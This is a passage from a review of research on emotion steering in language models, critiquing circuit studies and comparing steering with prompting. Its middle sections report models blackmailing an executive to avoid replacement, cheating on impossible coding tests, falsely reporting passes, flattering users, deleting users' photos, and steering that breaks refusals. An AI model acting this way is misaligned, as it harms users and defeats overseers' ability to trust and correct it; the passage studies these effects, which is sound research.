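|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neurons | 4 | −214 | −0.4 |
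| Remove neurons | 128 | −632 | −10 |
| Add to neurons | 4 | +81 | +0.1 |
| Add to neurons | 128 | +235 | +2 |
| Remove heads | 1 | −107 | −129 |
| Remove heads | 4 | −312 | −210 |
| Remove heads | 8 | −512 | −323 |
| Add to heads | 1 | +43 | +1 |
| Add to heads | 8 | +165 | +22 |

The gap between the selected and random neurons is very large, but much of it follows from the method. Wang and colleagues selected neurons for their large dot products with v and then measured the dot product of the stream with v. Removing those neurons has to lower the score in that layer, while removing random neurons changes it little because most of them write almost nothing along v. The enhancement test has a similar problem, because random neurons probably have small activation differences, which would make the total push smaller too.

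The results for removing heads are much less convincing. Removing one random head per layer lowered the score more than removing the selected one, and removing eight random heads per layer had 63% of the effect of removing the eight selected ones. Removing any head from every layer may disturb the model enough to weaken the emotion. Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of removing heads only by the score, not by whether the replies became less emotional.

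#### Assembling the circuit

Wang and colleagues chose a circuit size of 560 components, an average of ten for each of the model's 56 attention layers and MLPs. To divide them up, they shifted the residual stream slightly along the local emotion direction after each attention layer and MLP, and measured how far the final activation moved along a reference direction for the emotion. Each attention layer and MLP gets a minimum number of components, and those with more influence on the final activation get more. The result is a circuit only in a loose sense, because it lists neurons and heads without the connections between them.

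The circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for heads. Wang and colleagues infer that neurons are mostly specific to one emotion, while attention heads form shared pathways. But these figures don't establish that heads are more shared than neurons, because a layer of this model has 8,192 neurons and only 24 heads, so heads would overlap more by chance. If one picked ten of each at random from a layer for each of two emotions, about 0.1% of the neurons and 42% of the heads would coincide, or about 26% of the heads when measured against all those in either set. These numbers are only rough, since the real circuits don't draw evenly from the layers. Still, the neuron overlap is dozens of times what chance would give, while the head overlap may be only a little higher than chance.

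#### Steering with the same directions

Adding v to Llama's residual stream at layers 11–20 gave 91% of the test replies the intended tone, according to GPT-4o-mini. Steering the circuit raised this to 99.65%. The circuit version adds activation differences inside the selected components, so it uses the same contrast as v but not the same vector. It also acts throughout the model instead of in ten layers, so the higher rate doesn't show that selecting components helps. Steering a random set of 560 components would have been a useful control, but Wang and colleagues report random controls only for the emotion score.

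In Qwen, steering with v worked for over 92% of replies for happiness and surprise, but for less than 5% for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. Steering the circuit at double strength succeeded 66% of the time on average, ranging from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. The anger direction could therefore be used to identify neurons that write along it, even though adding the direction almost never produced an angry reply. A different strength or range of layers might have worked better, but the result is a reason not to infer how well a direction works for steering from how well it works for circuit discovery, or vice versa.

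### Directions from instructions in Circuit Fingerprints

Saurez and colleagues also apply their method to emotions. They add a prefix such as "Answer with joy:" or "Answer with anger:" to a prompt, extract a direction from the instruction, and score each attention head by how strongly its output projects onto that direction. In Llama 3.2-1B, they then steer 25 of the 512 heads towards joy, anger, sadness, surprise or disgust, using the rule for styles described earlier. On average, the steered replies match the target emotion more often than replies produced with the instruction alone.

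Using emotion directions from instructions doesn't test the main hypothesis, which is about directions from lone answer tokens. A joyful reply has no single answer token, so another source of directions is reasonable. But directions from instructions are much closer to Wang and colleagues' method and to ordinary contrastive steering, and they would be just as likely to work if lone answer tokens contained no fingerprint. A closer test would run typical joyful words through the model on their own, compute a direction from them, and check whether it selects the same heads and steers as well as the instruction direction.

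Some of the procedure is also unclear. Saurez and colleagues first propose adding the direction to the residual stream, but then refer to the rule for individual heads. That rule subtracts a source emotion, and it isn't clear what to subtract when the original prompt is neutral. They chose the number of heads "based on performance" and don't mention using separate prompts to choose it, so the reported results may be somewhat optimistic. As with IOI, they report no test with random heads.

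Some of their examples suggest that the directions encode the instruction's wording. When the model was steered towards surprise, its weather forecast began with "A Weather Surprise!" and mentioned "a surprise weather system" and "a surprise cold front". A surprised speaker would rarely use the word so often. A classifier could count such a reply as a success even if steering had mainly made the model repeat the emotion's name.

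### Using attribution patching to choose a layer

Niranjan, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Conversations*, used a circuit method only to choose where to steer Llama 3.1-8B. They wanted to make the model more emotionally supportive and more open about feelings.

They first applied attribution patching to short prompts with a one-word completion. For empathy, the clean prompt was "The floods destroyed entire villages. That's", with the expected completion "devastating". The corrupted prompt described a child's death at a protest, with the expected completion "fine". They chose layer 2 for emotional support and layer 3 for disclosure based on these tests.

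Niranjan and colleagues built the steering vector from separate contrasting texts. For support, one side of the contrast included "That sounds really tough" and the other included a detached reply that suggested looking at the event rationally. They used GPT-4 to expand each pair to at least eleven, took the difference between the two sides' mean activations at the chosen layer, and added it to the last 15 tokens of each conversation.

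The effects were small. Steering for support raised the score for joyful words from 0.125 to 0.135 and for positive words from 0.230 to 0.249, but it also raised the score for fearful words from 0.057 to 0.063. Steering for disclosure raised the scores for joy, trust, sadness and fear. The vectors may have made the replies more emotional in general, or only less detached.

It's also doubtful that the patching found a place where the model processes emotion. The same tests led to layer 2 for negotiation style. The two empathy prompts describe different events in different words, and patching an early layer can have nearly the same effect as replacing the words. This might explain why the chosen layers are much earlier than the middle layers that most steering studies use. Niranjan and colleagues don't report how well the same procedure works at other layers, so the value of the patching step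 is unknown. They acknowledge that the specificity of their vectors needs more investigation.

### Emotion, style or instruction-following

None of these studies shows that the components it selects are specific to emotion. Wang and colleagues' method would also give a high score to a head that copies whatever style the system prompt names. Such a head would write "anger" in one run and "fear" in another, so it would look like part of a shared emotion pathway, but it might also copy the style named in "Always reply in rhyme". They instructed their judge to rate the style of each reply, which also makes it harder to separate emotion from style. Saurez and colleagues suggest that their own method would work for languages and for characters such as a pirate, but they don't compare the heads it would select in each case.

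In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this alternative seriously. They studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and chronically helpless. For each persona, they computed a difference of means in every head and measured how much that head contributed to the whole attention layer's persona vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three heads in layer 20 ranked highest for all six personas. In Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in layer 14 did.

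Steering these heads also gave the best balance between expressing a persona and writing coherently in 20 of 24 comparisons with other places to steer. One contrast was again useful for both finding and steering components, but these components seem to serve style or persona in general. Wang and colleagues used the same Qwen model, so researchers could check whether their emotion circuits contain these three heads.

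Izawa and colleagues also have some evidence that these heads aren't needed for following instructions in general. Removing the heads in layer 20 of Qwen sharply lowered the persona score but not scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. But IFEval mostly checks requirements such as length and format, so the heads could still be important for instructions about how to behave or sound, the kind that induced the personas and the emotions that Wang and colleagues studied.

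Vision-language models also seem to have a mixture of specific and shared components. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found earlier heads that specialised in groups of emotions and later heads that served all emotions. The later heads might also carry styles unrelated to emotion.

*Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) compared the selected components with 20 random sets of the same size and mix of heads and MLPs. The selected set had a larger effect than every random set, so it's unlikely that just any set of that size and mix would work as well. But a random set is unlikely to contain many of the components that control speaking style, so even better random controls wouldn't settle whether the selected components are specific to emotion or control speaking style in general.

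Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, also controlled for the size of the intervention. They computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models and removed the space the directions span from the activations while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. They compared this with removing random spaces, adjusting each removal so that it changed the activations by about the same amount. Removing the emotion space reduced accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random spaces did in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

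Removing the emotion space therefore seems to affect sentiment judgements more than the size of the disturbance would explain, at least for tweets. But joy is positive and anger is negative, so this also removes ordinary sentiment. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism".

Wang and colleagues' experiments lack a control that uses a style other than emotion. One could run their procedure with instructions to reply formally, in rhyme or like a pirate, and compare the resulting circuits with those for anger and fear. If removing the anger circuit made replies less angry but left them just as formal when the prompt asked for formality, that would be good evidence for a circuit specific to emotion. If removing it eliminated both the anger and the formality, the emotion directions would have led to components that control writing style in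 general.

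## Effects of emotion steering on refusal, flattery and decisions

Several groups have measured whether emotion steering changes what a model does as well as its tone. The behaviors they tested include refusing a request, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief and cheating on a test. If the vector for anger only made angry words more likely, steering with it could make refusals ruder but not less frequent.

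### Preferences, blackmail and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with the vectors they had computed from Claude's stories about 171 emotions. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from formatting data to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and then steered at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would then choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

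The same vectors also worked as detectors. In the unsteered model, activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly had higher ratings (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly had lower ratings (r = −0.74). Across 35 emotions, the strength of this correlation predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85). This is fairly direct evidence that one direction can serve for both detection and steering. But the emotion vectors differ most in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, which could explain much of the pattern. Steering at the words "format data into tables" may also work much like adding a pleasant adjective to them.

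The blackmail experiment is harder to explain that way. Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model because the final one was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of an activation, raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to 0%.

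Different emotions had different effects, so a general disturbance of the model would not explain these results. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the effect did not depend only on whether the emotion was pleasant. Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more likely, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Anger increased blackmail only up to a certain strength. At high strengths, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

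Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. They steered it at 10% of the typical activation length. Claude cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted the "desperate" direction and 70% when they added it. Adding "calm" instead of subtracting it lowered the share from about 65% to 10%. In one task, Claude had to sum long lists faster than Python allows. When steered towards desperation, it wrote a function that checked ten entries for even spacing and then applied a formula that only works for evenly spaced lists. Its text showed no signs of desperation, so emotional wording is unlikely to have caused the cheating. When they subtracted "calm" instead, the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before cheating.

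Flattery is more closely tied to tone. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model suggested coincidence and proposed a test, while the model with "loving" added told the user to stop fearing their "gift".

These effects are large and reverse when the vector is reversed, but they come from one model, whose weights are not public. They may not carry over to much smaller models. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a pressure vector made a 2-billion-parameter model 6.9 percentage points more likely to choose a shortcut but made a 0.8-billion-parameter model less likely to, though the test had only four prompts.

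#### What the experiments imply about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and depend on internal representations of it. They stress that this does not imply subjective experience. The vectors respond in the same way to the emotions of the user, Claude and fictional characters, and mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The team found no lasting mood, though its probes could have missed one.

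*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional comparison with animal emotions is only partly right. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the experiments on Claude show changes in output without this reorganisation.

### Desperation or a sense of failure

"Desperate" may also be the wrong name for what makes a model cheat. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) computed a "task badness" direction as a difference of means from 1,774 short texts about everyday tasks going well or badly. The instructions for the texts ruled out emotional words and direct statements about how the task was going, and none of the texts involved cheating. The task badness direction promotes tokens meaning "attempt" and "unable", whereas their desperation direction promotes words such as "despair" and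 "panic".

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B on two impossible programming tasks. On the first, the model normally cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the task badness direction, scaled to a quarter of the activation's length, reduced cheating to 39%, while subtracting desperation had a smaller effect. On the second, adding task badness raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Emotion was still relevant, because when they split the task badness direction into parts, the part related to mood reduced cheating the most.

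Task badness also predicted cheating to some extent. It rose over the ten turns before the model cheated, and the size of the rise separated cheating runs from others with an AUROC of 0.77. A fixed threshold couldn't reliably identify cheating, because 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which others cheated. The natural rise was only about a tenth as large as the change applied by steering, so the steering results don't show that a rise this small causes cheating. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the direction didn't distinguish runs that ended in cheating from honest failures.

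Stronger steering had a serious side effect. Subtracting task badness at half the activation's length eliminated cheating in Qwen, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. This setting would have looked best if only the cheating rate had been measured.

### A plane of valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm a person is). In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for both in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They started with GoEmotions, a set of 211,225 labelled texts, and kept those with exactly one label. For each of 27 emotions, they subtracted the mean activation for neutral texts from the mean for that emotion. They also asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the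 27 emotion words from −1 to 1. Llama rated excitement 0.87 and 0.93, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

They then used a penalised regression on the main principal components of the emotion vectors to find a direction w for valence such that

valence rating of emotion e ≈ (vₑ − v̄) · w

where vₑ is the vector for the emotion and v̄ the average over all 27, with the ratings also measured from their average. They found the arousal direction in the same way and made it perpendicular to the first.

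When Sun and colleagues projected the emotion vectors onto this plane, the points formed a rough ring with joy opposite sadness, as in a well-known psychological model. They measured how ring-like the points were by dividing their average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The best layers scored 4.1 in Llama, 3.1 in Qwen3-8B and 2.8 in Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a solid disc would also score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is weak in Qwen3-14B, the largest model.

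The valence axis is better supported than the arousal axis. Across 44,728 English words, projections onto the valence axis correlated with human ratings at 0.71, compared with 0.23 for the arousal axis. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues also found that the main axis of emotion vectors in two small open models matched valence about as well as it does in Claude.

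#### Refusal and sycophancy

Yet the arousal axis controlled behaviour more consistently. In Llama, adding arousal at the greatest strength reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Subtracting it raised refusals on OKTest, a set of safe requests, from 20% to 86%. At those strengths, however, 29–71% of outputs were abnormal text. A garbled reply isn't a refusal, so this may account for part of the drop to 5%. At two thirds of the greatest strength, refusals of harmful requests fell to 60%. Qwen3-14B needed about seven times as much steering, but its refusals fell from 90% to 67% with almost no abnormal text.

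Arousal also affected sycophancy, which Sun and colleagues measured by how often the model's multiple-choice answer matched the user's stated opinion. On political questions, the two matched 78% of the time without steering, 61% with less arousal and 84% with more. They write that their effects replicate in all three models, but their detailed results for sycophancy cover only Llama.

Valence and arousal don't predict the effects of individual emotion vectors. All six that Sun and colleagues tested increased refusals of harmful requests, from 86.5% to between 92.5% and 98.5% at the greatest strength they tried. Excitement and joy did so even though their high valence and arousal should reduce refusals. The cause may be a component for emotional writing in general, which remains in the vectors when one subtracts only neutral text. The valence and arousal axes lack this component, so if it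 promotes refusal, an emotion vector and an arousal vector can have opposite effects.

Nine random directions changed refusal by at most about 3 percentage points, so the effect of arousal isn't due only to disturbing the model's activations. But as with the refusal circuits, vectors for unrelated concepts would be a better control. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even a vector for conciseness made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to comply with harmful requests.

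### Steering through characteristic words

Sun and colleagues propose that steering affects behaviour through particular words, which they call lexical mediation. Llama's refusals and compliant replies tend to start differently. "I can't" appeared in 77% of refusals and in no compliant replies, while 19% of compliant replies began with "Here". The unembedding vectors of refusal words such as "can't" and "sorry" have, on average, lower valence and arousal than those of compliant words such as "sure" and "Here". Adding valence or arousal therefore raises the logits of the compliant words relative to the refusal words, and the model continues in line with its opening.

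The table gives their results for harmful requests.

| Arousal steering | Chance that the first token is a refusal word | Replies that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

The values in the two columns rise and fall together, as the account predicts. They would also do so if steering changed whether the model would refuse and the first word only reflected that change.

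To test whether 21 characteristic tokens have a causal effect, Sun and colleagues saved the tokens' logits at the first position of each reply and reused them at every later position. Freezing the logits this way reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing those of 21 random tokens had no effect. When they steered the model toward slightly lower arousal, freezing reduced refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%. They conclude that freezing makes the steering effect collapse, but steering raised refusals by 3.5 points without the freeze and by 18 points with it, which suggests that the effect grew.

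The freeze also leaves the first word's probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the opening is responsible. The frozen tokens apparently include "I", which has a very high logit at the start of a refusal. Keeping it that high in the middle of every sentence could easily garble the reply. Freezing random tokens would do less damage because they are mostly rare, so equally common words would make a fairer control.

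Two other interventions would be more informative. One is to steer the model as usual but take the first word from the unsteered model. The other is to leave the activations alone and change only the logits of the characteristic words, by as much as steering changes them. If lexical mediation is right, the first should remove most of the effect on refusal and the second should reproduce it.

There are already some reasons to doubt this explanation. The refusal and compliance words differ by 0.023 in average valence and only about 0.007 in average arousal, so valence should control refusal better than arousal does, but it doesn't. The effect also cannot depend on apologies in every model, because *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that about half of the models it covers hardly apologise when they refuse, though it could still depend on the word "can't" in those models.

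The account also fits refusal better than other behaviours. Words like "sure" have no obvious role in a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, where steering could instead act on the answer labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Claude cheated only after several failed attempts, so its opening words probably didn't determine whether it cheated. Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

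### Decisions in smaller open models

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered 23 models in scenarios based on economic games such as the ultimatum game, where one player offers to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They measured how far steering moved each decision as a fraction of the possible range, and how far it moved the decision in the direction that research on human emotions predicts.

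Lin and colleagues' random vectors make it possible to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of disturbing the model. Averaged over the 23 models when they reasoned step by step, emotion vectors and random vectors both moved decisions by 0.26 of the range. Movement in the predicted direction averaged 0.03 for emotion vectors and 0.003 for random ones. So emotion had a small effect of its own, but most of the movement was unrelated to it. Lin and colleagues also report statistically significant shifts in 256 of 378 conditions, but these are relative to no steering, which is a much easier test to pass than a comparison with random vectors.

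The controls in *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) give a more positive result. The researchers computed a pain direction by contrasting painful situations with frightening, unpleasant and neutral ones, then let Qwen 2.5 models press buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own. Unsteered models pressed them in 0–5% of trials, while steered or fine-tuned models did so in 51–94%, even when the button offered nothing in return. Steering with random vectors or a fear vector of the same length led to far fewer harmful choices. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 69%, so the harmful choices weren't just the result of a general loss of ability. Tagliabue and colleagues think the pain vector weakens the model's avoidance of harm more than it makes the model seek relief.

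#### Political answers

In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. In Mistral-7B, steering toward positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left, and steering toward negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions.

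The evidence comes from Mistral alone, because Qwen's answers were fixed on 89% of the statements and Gemma's on 95%. Positive emotions might also make a model agree with more statements of any kind, which would look like a shift to the left if more of the statements favoured left-wing policies than right-wing ones. Reversing the wording of each statement would test this.

#### Cheating in Gemma-2-2B

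*Emotion steering moves cheat* is a post about an experiment on Gemma-2-2B. In the experiment, the model has failed a programming task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again, but it can fake a pass by changing a setting. It cheated in 26% of runs without steering, 44% with calm and confidence added, and 4% with both subtracted. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its ban on text written with language models.

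With 50 runs per condition, the fall to 4% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise to 44% could be. An earlier run with different prompts and vectors gave 28% instead of 44%. The two language models that judged the replies agreed only moderately (κ = 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Adding the calm vector alone gave 22–33%, although its cosine similarity to the confident vector was 0.88, so the two should have had similar effects at similar strengths.

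The pattern didn't hold in other scenarios. When the model could copy a stored answer, every kind of emotion steering reduced cheating, from 46% to 24% or less. When it could send a false result to a server, adding calm and confidence lowered cheating from 56% to 43%. These results are too inconsistent to show that calm or confidence makes models cheat, and in Claude, calm reduced cheating.

*Emotion steering moves cheat* also compares detection with steering. Within a condition, a linear probe separated cheating replies from honest ones well. But subtracting the directions from two such probes changed the cheating rate by 10 points or less in most comparisons. One comparison showed a drop of 30 points, but only according to one of the judges. A direction from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions, which had not been trained to detect cheating, changed the cheating rate by 14–52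 points in seven of nine tests. The probe experiment had only 30–50 replies per condition, so it could have missed an effect of about 20 points in any one of them.

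## Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is the simplest way to make a model express an emotion. Saurez and colleagues compared their emotion steering in Llama 3.2-1B with instructions such as "Answer with joy:". A classifier assigned the target emotion to 69.8% of the steered replies and 53.1% of the prompted ones. The researchers take this main result as a sign that intervening on a circuit can control a model more precisely than prompting can.

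The averages combine five emotions with very different results. Saurez and colleagues don't state how many replies they classified, but all ten of their percentages are multiples of 1/49 (for example, 24/49 is 49.0% and 43/49 is 87.8%), so there were probably 49 replies per emotion and method. The approximate 95% intervals in the last column depend on this inference.

| Emotion | Instruction | Steering | Difference (points) | Interval |
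|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 49.0% | 87.8% | +38.8 | +22 to +56 |
| Sadness | 53.1% | 89.8% | +36.7 | +20 to +53 |
| Surprise | 32.7% | 79.6% | +46.9 | +30 to +64 |
| Disgust | 75.5% | 67.3% | −8.2 | −26 to +10 |
| Anger | 55.1% | 24.5% | −30.6 | −49 to −12 |
| Average | 53.1% | 69.8% | +16.7 | +9 to +24 |

Steering clearly helped with joy, sadness and surprise, and clearly hurt with anger. The 49 replies for disgust are too few to tell whether it helped or hurt. The interval for the average applies only to these five emotions. If we treat them as a sample of emotions in general, the interval widens to about −26 to +59 points, so the average is a poor predictor of how steering would do on another emotion.

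Surprise alone accounts for more than half of the average gain, and the weather forecast steered towards surprise kept repeating the word "surprise". Steering towards anger failed, perhaps partly because the classifier counted the resulting text as disgust. One reply steered towards disgust begins "Ugh, are you kidding me?", which could just as well be angry. Saurez and colleagues don't report which emotions the classifier assigned to the text steered towards anger.

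A vector taken from an instruction can work better than the instruction itself, but the comparison may favor steering. Saurez and colleagues chose the number of steered heads by performance, and they mention no attempt to improve the wording of the instruction.

### Other emotion experiments

In Wang and colleagues' emotion experiments, prompting left little room for improvement. Llama-3.2-3B expressed the right emotion in 98.96% of test replies when prompted to, compared with 91.22% with the plain steering vector and 99.65% with circuit steering. The test used 480 events and six emotions, so prompting failed in about 30 of 2,880 replies and circuit steering in about 10.

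On Qwen2.5-7B, prompting was much more reliable than steering. It worked 84–96% of the time for every emotion across both sets of events, while the plain vector worked less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. Safety training, which Wang and colleagues suspect caused the vector's failures, can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen still replied angrily when asked to.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports a test much closer to that of Saurez and colleagues. It used 50 of Konen and colleagues' prompts and an emotion classifier, but a larger model, Llama-3-8B. The table gives success rates in percent. For Wang and colleagues, each cell lists prompting, the plain vector and circuit steering. For Guardieiro and colleagues, each cell lists the instruction, a difference-of-means vector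 and the instruction with boosted attention (explained below).

| Emotion | Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Guardieiro and colleagues, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 97.5 / 99.6 / 99.8 | 90.8 / 93.3 / 86.7 | 38 / 90 / 66 |
| Sadness | 99.8 / 96.0 / 100 | 87.3 / 4.9 / 56.7 | 60 / 74 / 94 |
| Surprise | 97.5 / 67.7 / 100 | 94.2 / 92.6 / 94.8 | 100 / 6 / 100 |
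| Disgust | 99.4 / 93.8 / 100 | 88.3 / 3.7 / 100 | 98 / 42 / 98 |
| Anger | 100 / 93.3 / 98.1 | 95.8 / 0.6 / 18.3 | 70 / 54 / 78 |
| Fear | 99.6 / 96.9 / 100 | 93.5 / 0.0 / 40.6 | 50 / 50 / 92 |
| Average | 99.0 / 91.2 / 99.7 | 91.7 / 32.5 / 66.2 | 69 / 53 / 88 |

In all three models, the plain vectors did better than the instruction for joy and worse for anger and disgust. Saurez and colleagues found the same pattern in their steering experiment. For surprise, steering did better than the instruction by 47 points in Llama 3.2-1B but worse by 94 points in Llama-3-8B.

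The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. A model could take "Answer with surprise:" as a request for a surprising answer. Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to respond "as if you are feeling" surprise and to express it clearly. Their instruction worked 100% of the time, compared with 33% for the shorter one, although their model is also about eight times as large.

The two studies also judged replies differently. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini the target emotion and asked whether the style of the reply matched it. Guardieiro and colleagues used a classifier to score each reply for several emotions, and counted a success only if the target emotion scored above 0.5. If the target is anger, a reply that scores 0.45 for anger and 0.50 for disgust fails the classifier test, but a judge asked only whether it sounds angry would probably accept it. If steering tends to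 produce mixtures of emotions and prompting produces purer ones, changing the judge could reverse their ranking.

Results also depend on what the model is replying to. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen's circuit towards sadness, the steering worked for 32% of positive events and 96% of negative ones. Steering towards happiness worked for 100% of positive events and 60% of negative ones. A test with mostly unpleasant events would make the method look better at producing sadness than happiness.

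#### Making an instruction stronger

Guardieiro and colleagues' own method, InstABoost, keeps the instruction and makes every attention head attend to it more. Before each head normalises its attention weights, the method adds a constant B to the scores of the instruction's tokens. This multiplies their unnormalised weights by M = e^B, so if the instruction normally gets a share a of a head's attention, its new share is

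a′ = aM / (aM + 1 − a)

With a = 0.1 and M = 10, the share rises from 10% to 53%. Across the six emotions, the method raised success from 69% to 88%, while average fluency hardly changed, going from 1.76 to 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 2. An ordinary instruction therefore has less effect than it could. When steering beats prompting, it may be because researchers can adjust the strength of a vector but usually don't adjust the strength of a prompt.

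The steering vector outperformed the instruction for joy and sadness, but its text was less fluent, scoring about 1.2 compared with about 1.8 for the instruction. For surprise, the vector's fluency score was only 0.2, so steering had mostly ruined the text.

Steering vectors have a clearer advantage over prompting when a model refuses to follow the instruction. On harmful requests, telling the model to begin with "Sure" and answer anyway never worked, while the best steering method succeeded 66% of the time and random vectors succeeded 83% of the time. Disturbing the model seems to be enough to break its refusals, so success on this task is very weak evidence that a vector represents anything in particular.

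### Personality traits, public figures and exact words

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts had the form "You are [persona description]", and the steering vectors were differences of means at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
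|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible, since a vector for Marie Curie might make the model sound like a scientist without making it mention radium.

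However, the steered replies were much less coherent, averaging 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting, and much less relevant to the question, averaging 44.0 compared with 78.6 or more. With differences this large, steering's three-point advantage on personality is hard to count as a win. Low coherence may even have raised some of steering's scores. For example, steering increased hallucination by over 60 points more than prompting did, and replies that stray from the question may well look like hallucination.

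Some of the paper's results don't fit its conclusion. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, character types reached some of the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, the opposite of the order in the table. They don't explain the difference. They also steered at only one layer, which they acknowledge may be the wrong one for some behaviours. The caption of one figure gives Llama-2-70B as the prompted model. If that is correct, the comparison is between two different models.

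Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varied how specific the target was. At the first level, the goal might be enthusiasm. At the second, it might be enthusiasm expressed through celebratory emphasis, and at the third, enthusiasm that includes the word "hooray". Their benchmark covers sentiment, personality and features of language. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 4 for the target, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Averaged over the three domains and three models with 7–9 billion parameters, the scores are:

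| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained steering vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad goals, all four methods are fairly close. The trained vector does slightly better than a prompt without examples but worse than a prompt with three. Giving the prompt three examples is fair, because the vector was trained on 70 pairs of examples per concept.

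Steering with the difference of means almost always failed to make the model use an exact word, which a prompt can name. This method averages over many activations, and a single required word probably has little effect on the average.

### AxBench

AxBench is the best-known benchmark for comparing steering with prompting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A typical task is to work the Golden Gate Bridge into the answer to an unrelated question. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the score is again the harmonic mean:

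score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so mentioning the bridge more often can't make up for ignoring the question.

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five questions and tested the best one on five others. They also measured detection on separate texts, so the results are useful for the question of shared directions. The table includes LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

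| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
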